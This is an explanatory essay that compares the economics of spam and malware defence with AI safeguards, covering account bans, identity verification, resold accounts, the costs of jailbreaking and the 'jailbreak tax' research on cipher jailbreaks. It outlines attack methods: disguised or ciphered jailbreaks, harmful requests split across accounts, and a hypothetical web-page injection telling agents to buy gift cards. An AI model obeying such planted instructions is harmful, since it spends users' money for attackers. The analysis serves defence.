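The largest providers could also make other people's servers identify themselves, which Josephsen, a systems administrator at a small hosting company, could not do. In October 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Google would require authentication from anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, starting by February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with a threshold of 5,000 messages to its consumer services. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* says that SPF and DKIM must both pass and the domain must have a DMARC record. Microsoft at first sent mail that broke the rules to the junk folder and planned to reject it later. But Valimail's *Microsoft is tightening email sender requirements* says that a domain can satisfy the DMARC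 requirement with a policy of "none", which means that its owner doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries.

The reported effects are large. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. The 2024 rules cut such messages by 65%, or 265 billion, that year, according to later Google figures relayed in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also counted 2.5 million domains that set up authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024.

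These figures measure compliance, not spam. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when an honest shop publishes its authentication records, but also when a spammer publishes them for a new domain. The reduction of about 725 million messages a day is also small compared with the nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day that Gmail was already blocking before the rules began. Google added the sender rules partly because badly configured bulk senders gave attackers somewhere to hide, but it kept its content filters, so work continues on both of Josephsen's fronts 20 years later.

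### Reputation for files

Antivirus companies have applied the same idea to programs. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a Symantec system that estimates a file's reputation from the computers that have it. A file found mostly on computers full of malware is suspect, whatever its code looks like. The team tested the system on 60 terabytes of file reports, which formed a network of about a billion nodes.

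Each computer $i$ that holds the file contributes a probability $m_i$ that the file is malicious. From a neutral starting point, the method, called belief propagation, combines them like this:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i m_i}{\prod_i m_i + \prod_i (1-m_i)}$$

This has the same form as Graham's formula for spam, with computers in place of words. If three computers contribute invented values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the file's score is 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.048), or 0.84. The system uses that score to update its judgement of the three computers, then updates the scores of their other files, and repeats the calculation over the whole network.

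*Guilt by Association* (2014) describes a later system, Aesop, which looks for files that often appear together on the same machines. It caught 99.61% of malware while flagging one harmless file in 10,000. It also identified 79% of malicious files more than a week before the best existing techniques did.

Repacking a virus for each victim doesn't help against such a system and may hurt, since the new file has no record and an antivirus program can warn about it for that reason alone. But a huge number of harmless files also exist on only one computer, such as a program that a student has just written. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* returned to examining the contents of these files. Its classifier caught 92% of the malicious files left after earlier screening, with a false positive rate of 1.4%. That false positive rate is 140 times Aesop's, although the two studies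 used different files.

Code signing lets a new file benefit from its publisher's record. A software company gets a certificate from an authority that has checked its identity, then signs each program with a private key, much as a mail server signs messages in DKIM. Windows can then show who published the program and detect whether anyone has altered it. Attackers respond by stealing keys. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, installed drivers with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, whose keys the attackers had apparently stolen. An authority can revoke a stolen certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft.

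### Accounts at AI companies

The main advantage of account enforcement against cross-modal attacks is that a developer who catches an attacker in one modality can block them in every modality. Suppose someone tries to jailbreak a chatbot with a photographed note, then a recording, then typed text, and the developer's filters detect only the typed attempt. Closing the account also blocks the next photographed note, even though the filters still can't detect the attack in it. But an attacker whose attempts all go unnoticed never gets a bad record, so the developer still needs some other check to catch at least one attempt.

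Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans. The table combines its figures for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) with those from its January and July 2026 reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
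| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, but the increase is weak evidence about jailbreaks because the totals include other offences, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The share of bans overturned also rose, which suggests that faster enforcement brought more mistakes. The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than 42,000, since some innocent people won't have appealed.

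A developer can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might easily produce. The scale of the campaign becomes obvious only when somebody connects the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or similar requests.

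These accounts were copying Claude's abilities, not jailbreaking it, but linking accounts could also expose a harmful request split across several conversations. An attacker might upload a photograph on Monday and ask about the object in it from another account on Tuesday. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time would classify both as harmless.

Other companies hold some of the evidence. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed on signals of its own, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Sharing matters because attackers may use different AI models for different parts of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. A ban by one developer leaves the other models available to them.

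### Identity checks for sensitive abilities

In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the company to use verification to block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that the programme did not verify individual users.

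In February 2026, OpenAI introduced checks on individuals with Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who do security work. Applicants show a government ID and pass further checks on their identity and device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A verified account is worth stealing, so OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to add a physical security key, which means a thief needs more than the password.

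Judging who is asking reduces false positives. Suppose one in 20 anonymous people who ask for a working exploit intends harm, compared with one in 2,000 verified testers. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a company could reasonably refuse the first group and help the second, even if their requests were identical.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

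| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests on power grids or flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

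Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access might show an industry accreditation, while a small firm without one needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approval relaxes the filters but doesn't remove them, and extortion and denial-of-service attacks remain forbidden to everyone. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it finds any.

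Switching filters off for a large group of trusted people is riskier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. If one in 10,000 of them had bad intentions, that would be five people.

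### When the account holder is the victim

Knowing who the user is helps much less with prompt injection. The recruiter who received the doctored CV might pass any identity check, and the candidate who wrote it may have no account with the developer.

The developer would have to judge the author of the material instead. Email systems already do some of this work, so an assistant could note whether a message passed DMARC and give one from an unfamiliar domain less influence than one from a colleague. A marketplace for agent skills could verify its publishers and ban any who upload malware. Camera makers and software companies have developed signed records that can show what device or program made an image and how it was later edited.

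Most legitimate pictures have no such record, so its absence proves little. When an agent takes a screenshot, the railway's timetable, a stranger's advert and perhaps a passenger's comment merge into one new picture, and any signature on the original advert is lost. Trusted people can also pass on an attack without knowing it, for example when a colleague forwards a document with hidden text.

Labels showing where material came from seem most useful for limiting what that material can make an agent do, which is how CaMeL uses them. Even a message from a verified colleague doesn't need to be able to make the agent send the user's passwords anywhere.

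### Privacy and exclusion

Many people would rather not photograph their passport to use a chatbot. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its personal plans for ID and biometric data, and Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* complains that the policy doesn't explain when the company would ask. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor called Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them or use them for training.

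This reduces the danger of misuse by Anthropic. It gives less protection against a break-in at Persona or a legal demand for the records, and it won't reassure someone who would ask a medical question only if they could stay anonymous. A better answer is to ask for ID only when a user wants unusually dangerous help, and the cybersecurity programmes mostly work that way. But Anthropic may also ask for ID during "routine platform integrity checks", which could affect anyone.

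Identity checks can also shut out people who have done nothing harmful. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports reported losing access, while others reported keeping it. A passport doesn't show where someone lives now, and it is a poor guide to what they will do with a model.

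Legitimate security researchers have complaints too. An independent tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access without an organisation. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region. The company also once removed some members' access because of its own technical error, then made them apply again.

Defenders of the programmes can reply that refusals are often temporary. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this is one person's experience. A lack of identity checks can also exclude more people. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and said it had no other way to comply, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models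 after US bars foreign use* (2026).

### Bought accounts

People blocked by AI companies can use other people's accounts, much as spammers used other people's computers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy access to Claude abroad and resell it inside China. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* cites Anthropic's discovery of a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion, and describes middlemen constantly looking to replace blocked accounts.

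Resale also makes an account's reputation less reliable. If a transfer station sends many customers' requests through one account, a few jailbreak attempts may go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary programming questions. Banning the account also cuts off the honest customers, just as blocking a shared mail server stops its innocent users' mail.

Identity checks have not ended the trade in accounts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that Chinese sellers responded by using synthetic documents and looking for real people to pose as account owners. This takes more work than registering another email address. A stand-in has only one face and a few documents, so a developer that finds the same person behind several accounts can close them together. How much this slows an attacker depends on the price of another account. Identity checks also do nothing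 about open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

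## The case for making attacks unprofitable

The price of another account matters because most spammers and malware authors are trying to make money. They give up a method that loses money, even if it still gets past some filters. Supporters of economic defences therefore want to raise attackers' costs, or cut their income, faster than the attackers can adapt. Such defences can also keep working when attackers change how they disguise their messages. A spammer who moves an advert from text into a picture has a new way past the filter but still needs a way to collect the customer's money.

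### What a million spam messages earned

Outsiders had little more than anecdotes about the income from spam until Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008) from inside Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers under a criminal's control. Storm passed its orders from a few master servers through intermediate machines, or proxies, to the workers that sent the spam. The team infected eight of its own machines, which Storm accepted as proxies, and changed the orders passing through them so that the links in the spam led to the team's websites. One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. It showed an error when a visitor tried to check out, and the team counted that as a sale.

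The same people would have received the same spam without the study, but the links would have taken them to the criminals' sites. These are the results for the pharmacy emails over 26 days:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

Spammers needed about 12.4 million emails for each sale. The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, an average of $97.57, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products.

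The profit on a million messages is

$$\pi = 10^6\, q\, m - c$$

where $q$ is the chance that a message leads to a sale, $m$ is the spammer's share of the sale and $c$ is the cost of sending a million messages. Here $q$ is 28 divided by 347,590,389, or about 0.00000008. Pharmacies paid spammers a commission of roughly half, so $m$ is about $48.78 and the income from a million messages is $3.93. Hiring someone to send them cost just under $80, which would have meant a loss of about $76.

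Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners were advertising for themselves, in which case their main expense would have been paying two or three good programmers. The pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only the owners had a reason to send. The team observed about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated from this that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day, far less than a widely quoted claim of "millions and millions of dollars every day".

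A small improvement in filters can ruin a business with such thin margins. Suppose that sending a million messages cost Storm's owners $1, and that filters were blocking 98% of their spam at the time. Both figures are invented. If sales are proportional to the number of messages that reach an inbox, the profit changes like this:

| Spam blocked | Income per million sent | Profit with own botnet ($1) | Profit with hired sender ($80) |
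|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $3.93 | $2.93 | –$76.07 |
| 99% | $1.96 | $0.96 | –$78.04 |
| 99.5% | $0.98 | –$0.02 | –$79.02 |

Raising the share of spam the filter blocks from 98% to 99% removes two thirds of the owners' profit, and raising it to 99.5% removes the rest, so a filter that misses one message in 200 could still put them out of business. But at 99% they could restore their old profit by sending about three times as much, so a better filter may at first lead to more spam.

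Real filters varied widely. Of the pharmacy emails sent to the team's test accounts, Hotmail let none into the inbox, Gmail let in about seven in 100,000, and a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let in 131 in 100,000. Much of Storm's income probably came from people with weak filters, so improving Gmail's would hardly have reduced it.

Twenty-eight sales are a small sample, and some of those buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. They conclude more generally that spammers on such narrow margins should be vulnerable to new defences.

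### Three banks

A defender who wants to raise an attacker's costs should look for what the attacker finds hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders with the shops behind them. One order began with an email showing a picture of pills and their prices. The shop had registered its web address through a Russian company, its server was in Brazil and its payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

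Most of what a spam-advertised shop needed was cheap to replace. Web addresses often cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and hosting from companies that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. But a shop also needed a merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, and getting one from a bank took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who would provide one in under five days, and the middlemen held back part of a shop's takings in case of trouble.

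Few banks would accept such customers, and just three handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software in the study. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many shops changed banks, only one new bank appeared. They proposed that banks in Western countries refuse certain card payments to the banks on a "financial blacklist". Defenders are usually slower than attackers, but here they could use a few test purchases to update the list faster than a shop could open a new account.

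### What happened when the payments stopped

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy something from a shop that was counterfeiting its products, and the card network would trace the payment to a bank. The bank then had to act or risk a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes for about two years. These organisations ran such shops and paid spammers to advertise them. In all but a handful of cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. A programme that had to leave its bank could also lose the money the bank was holding back, often more than $1 million.

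The pirated software trade collapsed after one large manufacturer complained about every programme and pursued each new account that a programme opened. Even banks used to risky customers then had no reason to accept a programme as a client. In late 2011 a member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later the same member wrote that all the programmes had closed.

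Pharmacies held out better. The table shows what McCoy and colleagues found when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its merchant accounts had gone out of use:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
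| Went through at another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly pushed pharmacies from bank to bank, but the table contains no evidence that they put pharmacies out of business. The software figures suggest that complaints did put software sellers out of business, but they come from only 16 accounts. Messages from inside the software trade are better evidence that it collapsed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign against software worked because it covered the whole trade, which was smaller and less profitable than the pharmacy trade.

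The pharmacies that survived tried to detect the test purchases. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a photo of their ID. One advertiser complained that after a programme introduced this rule, only about 10% of his orders went through. These shops faced the same false positive problem as a spam filter, because checks strict enough to stop investigators also drove away customers. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspicious buyers.

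Others hid what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. By the end of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One programme that sold software took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were fragile because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned about them.

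Attempts to sell pirated software for Bitcoin failed. VDOS, a site that knocked other websites offline for a fee, turned to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. Ransomware victims may not have that choice. Those who badly need their files back have a strong reason to learn how Bitcoin works, so cutting off card payments would do little against ransomware.

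### Postage paid in computing time

Because email is so cheap to send, several computer scientists proposed making the sender's computer do some work for each message. In hashcash, the best-known scheme, the computer looks for a number that, when combined with the recipient's address and the date, gives a hash, or checksum, starting with a required number of binary zeros. The sender can find this number only by trial and error, which takes about $2^k$ tries for $k$ zeros, while the recipient can check it with one. An honest sender would hardly notice a few seconds' work, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need a great many computers.

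In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put the cost of a spammer's computer, with electricity and an internet connection, at about $1 a day, and allowed another $1 for the spammer's pay. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents a message, and the pair thought that price could return. At 0.1 cents, a spammer covers the $2 with 2,000 messages a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so to keep each computer below that number the puzzle must take

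$$\frac{86{,}400}{2{,}000} = 43.2 \text{ seconds}$$

An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, leaving out mailing lists. A limit of 2,000 a day would have to be set for fast machines, because spammers would buy them, and even the fairest puzzles took four times as long on slow ones. Someone with an old computer could therefore send about 500 messages a day, roughly eight times the average.

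Spammers could also avoid buying computers by hijacking other people's. Laurie and Clayton supposed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. To bring spam down to 1% of legitimate email, each machine would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. That limit is only about four times what an average legitimate user's computer sends.

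Many honest people send more email than average, especially in bursts. The pair checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that a daily limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending some of their mail. Hijacked machines can solve puzzles day and night, while many people switch on a computer shortly before they write. The stricter hourly limit, about 11 messages, would have affected 13% of customers.

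Requiring computation for each email would thus have burdened people who used their own computers more than criminals who used stolen ones. Later proposals tried to reduce the burden by giving easier puzzles to senders with good reputations. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* rejected one attempt to revive the idea because so many hijacked machines were online. Laurie and Clayton thought schemes with exceptions for trusted senders would be complex and fragile.

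### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. Six large botnets lost contact with the servers that controlled them, and Google (2009) measured a 70% drop in spam.

The drop helped spam filtering less than its size suggests. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the mail arriving at another British provider and found that the spam that disappeared was disproportionately easy to filter. Some of the provider's customers rejected any message sent to an address that didn't exist. This rule stopped up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and about 50,000 afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of what remained.

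Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam was back to its old volume by the second half of March 2009. Spam recovered even faster after later shutdowns, within a month of one hosting company's closure and within two days of another's, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves, but spam levels held fairly steady in early 2010 because spammers could buy or rent another botnet.

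Disconnecting one company reduced spam for four months, which was a good result for a single action. The reduction didn't last because control servers were cheap to replace. Merchant accounts were harder to replace, since a pirate software shop that lost one had few other banks to try.

### Why image spam declined

Image spam, which mostly advertised shares, declined in 2007. A stock spammer buys shares in a tiny company, sends millions of emails predicting that the price will rise, and sells to the people who believe them. The victims buy through their own brokers, so the spammer needs no website, merchant account or clickable link, and a picture of the company's name is enough.

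On 8 March 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2007) suspended trading in 35 companies that spammers had been promoting. The suspensions lasted ten business days, according to CBS News, which put the volume of such emails at about 100 million a week. The SEC didn't identify the senders, but it could still hurt them, because anyone who had bought the shares to sell at the peak couldn't sell them while trading was suspended. In a later release, the SEC credited its enforcement with a reported 30% drop in financial spam and said complaints about spam had halved.

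This is decent evidence that the suspensions hurt stock spammers, even though it comes from the agency that ordered them. It is weaker evidence about images, because a 30% drop in stock spam would explain only a similar drop in the images that carried it, and the remaining stock spammers could have kept using images.

Better filters are another possible cause. Graham-Cumming thought in November 2006 that filters were coping, and the tests by Biggio and colleagues support his view. But image spam was still common that winter, so filters alone don't explain the timing unless spammers took months to notice that their images weren't producing sales.

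Pictures also took more bandwidth to send. Laurie and Clayton's spammer could upload 256 kilobits, or 32 kilobytes, a second. Suppose a text message takes 4 kilobytes and one with a picture takes 32, which are invented but plausible sizes. The spammer can then send either eight text messages a second or one picture, so a picture has to bring in eight times as much money to be as profitable. Pictures might have done so while filters couldn't read them, but probably not once filters caught most of them too. Filters and file size may therefore have combined to make pictures less profitable, at about the same time as the SEC made their most common use less profitable.

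The later history fits an economic explanation better than a purely technical one. In March 2010 Google saw the average size of spam messages grow by 30%, and took this as a sign that image spam was returning, as it had in the spring of 2009. Google attributed the return to spammers reusing image templates, which let them start new campaigns faster. Filters had presumably not become worse at reading pictures. An AI developer who sees few attacks through pictures should be cautious about dropping checks on pictures, because attackers may return when pictures take less effort to use.

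### What jailbreakers want

Some jailbreakers want money. They may use a model to write scam messages or malware, or sell working jailbreaks to people who do. Others want the status of being first to break a new model. A few want dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

A bug bounty like Anthropic's can attract the first two groups. It offers hackers an income without the risk of prison, and it can also offer public credit. But someone who wants to build a weapon has no reason to sell the jailbreak that gives them the instructions.

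Bounties also give a rough idea of what a jailbreak costs. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest filter without finding a universal jailbreak. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that time would be worth $173,600. A criminal would have to expect a large income from a jailbreak to risk that much work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates what an attack costs by measuring how long its experts need to carry it out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. This roughly 40-fold increase shows that safeguards can make attacks much more expensive without making them impossible. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and expert hours will be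 a worse guide to cost as attackers automate the work.

### The fraudster and the single answer

At $100 an hour, the institute's figures mean that a jailbreak cost about $17 for the first model and $700 for the second. Whether $700 deters someone depends mostly on how often they can use the jailbreak. It pays if

$$n(v - c) > F$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding it, $n$ is the number of uses before the developer blocks it, $v$ is the value of each use and $c$ is the running cost of each use, including replacement accounts.

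In a hypothetical example, a fraudster earns $2 from each scam script the model writes and spends 50 cents of it on running costs. The fraudster gains $1.50 a script, so a $17 jailbreak pays for itself after 12 scripts and a $700 one after 467. If the developer notices the pattern and blocks the $700 jailbreak after 100 scripts, the fraudster has earned back only $150 and loses $550. The developer can make this fraud unprofitable by making jailbreaks harder to find, blocking them sooner or making accounts more expensive.

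For someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, $n$ is 1, and blocking the jailbreak the next day is too late. They will pay $700 if the answer is worth more than that to them, and $700 is little compared with the cost of laboratory equipment. Making the jailbreak ten times as expensive might still not stop a well-funded group.

The extra hours do help in other ways. Many people who want such instructions couldn't find a jailbreak themselves, and hiring an expert means telling someone else about the plan. Seven hours of failed attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the account than ten minutes do. For the most dangerous requests, these effects matter more than the money an attacker spends on an expert's time.

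A fraudster can also switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, much as spammers moved to another botnet. If a free open-weight model writes scam scripts well enough, making it cost $700 to jailbreak the best commercial model protects that company's reputation but may not prevent much fraud.

### Prompt injection as a business

People who plant prompt injections on websites to make money are much closer to spammers. They can put the same instructions in front of a huge number of AI agents, and they need only a few to follow them. The criminals who uploaded more than 300 malicious skills to one marketplace also seem to have worked in bulk.

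Suppose an image on a web page instructs AI agents to buy a $50 gift card and send the code to the attacker. If a million agents see the page and one in 100,000 obeys, the attacker gets ten gift cards, worth $500. A defence that stops nine of those ten purchases would reduce the income to $50, which might not cover the cost of attracting the visitors. As with spam, a defence can make attacks unprofitable even though some still work.

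AI agents may be more likely than people to buy from spammers. In *Spamalytics*, about one in 265,000 emails offering fake postcard software persuaded someone to run the program, while one in 12.4 million sales emails led someone to try to buy something. People are presumably more careful when they have to pay, but an agent with a saved card may treat a purchase like any other step in its task.

The gift card scheme shares the weakness that Levchenko and colleagues found in spam, because the attacker has to turn the agent's mistake into money. A card network could trace fraudulent purchases to the shops that benefit, and a gift card company could delay codes bought by agents or cancel them after a complaint. An agent's developer could cap its spending or ask the user to confirm payments to new recipients.

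These measures work less well against an attacker who has chosen one valuable victim. A prompt injection written for the agent that pays a particular company's invoices might earn more from one transfer than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned in a month. That attacker can spend weeks preparing, fail hundreds of times, and still make a profit.

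## Whether disguise costs the attacker anything

Disguising a request may make the model's answer worse, even for an attacker with plenty of time and money. If putting a request in a picture has this effect, a content filter is useful even when it can't read every picture, because it pushes attackers towards disguises that get them worse answers. If the disguise doesn't worsen the answer, a filter that misses it achieves nothing, and the arguments for limiting behaviour, checking accounts and removing profits become stronger.

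Spammers "have to deliver their message", as Graham put it, so however they distorted an advert, customers still had to be able to read it. In 2007 spammers were sending distorted share tips in PDF files. A manager at the anti-spam company Cloudmark told The Register (2007) that these were "a kind of Turing test for spam filters", since people could read them easily and computers couldn't.

Malware authors don't have to keep their code readable, because a processor carries out disguised instructions exactly. A repacked password stealer takes the same passwords as the original.

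A model handles disguised requests less predictably than a processor runs disguised code. The model may fail to decode the request, or decode it correctly and then give a poor answer.

### What people and models can read

Models can barely read some text that people read easily. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut eight-letter words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) drew one phrase in sharp outlines over another in soft shading, then showed the pictures to ten people and six newer models.

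| Text | Read by people | Read by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-words on top of each other | 100% | at most 20% |
| Sharp outlines | 99.7% | 80–100% |
| Soft shading under the outlines | 96.3% | at most 1% |
| The same shading, with the picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 98.7% | 94–100% |

Telling the models exactly how the two layers worked hardly helped. Shrinking the picture did, because it wiped out the outlines.

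These disguises would have suited a spammer well, but they are useless for a jailbreak if the model can't read them. However, a jailbreaker can use disguises that a spammer couldn't, such as Morse code, which few customers would decode but a capable model may decode without being asked. Models also cope well with bad spelling. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models recover scrambled words about as well as people do.

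### How researchers measure the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the loss in quality of a model's answers caused by the jailbreak itself. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model gets right, counting only the questions it doesn't refuse. Leaving out refusals separates the jailbreak tax from the attack success rate, so the answers can be nearly worthless even when the jailbreak gets past the model's refusals every time.

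Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, both of which broke a request into pieces and had the model obscure its answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under the other. For the first, the relative loss is

$$\frac{74.2 - 32.3}{74.2} \approx 0.56$$

or 56%, and for the second it is 34%. Even these figures flatter the disguised model, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would score 25%. The first disguise left it only 7.3 points above guessing, compared with 49.2 points normally, so it had lost about 85% of its advantage over a guesser.

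Researchers use harmless questions because they can't easily check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić and colleagues made Llama models refuse questions about maths or biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to be about bombs and other forbidden subjects. The model's safety training made it refuse these. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether an odd setting alone confused the model.

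The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Attacks in which a second language model kept rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy on maths by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of forbidden answers reduced it only a little. Larger Llama models did not generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and the loss was not generally greater on harder maths.

### Stronger models lose less

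Newer models gave a different result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and most came from people who had attacked real safeguards. Each jailbreak's score is the best from ten ways of asking the question. The table shows the weakest model and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at full reasoning effort, on five biology and science tests. The second column shows the average number of points that models gained from reasoning before they answered.

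| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 7 | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT Text | 7 | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17 | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
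| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's average accuracy loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, it lost only 3.5%. The CloningScenarios questions are very long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each. Across the study, accuracy fell more with jailbreaks that added more tokens, but not with those that merely used unusual text.

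Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding. In transcripts from GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.5 could decode four of the ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that can't decode the question will do badly on any test, which may be why Haiku's losses are so similar.

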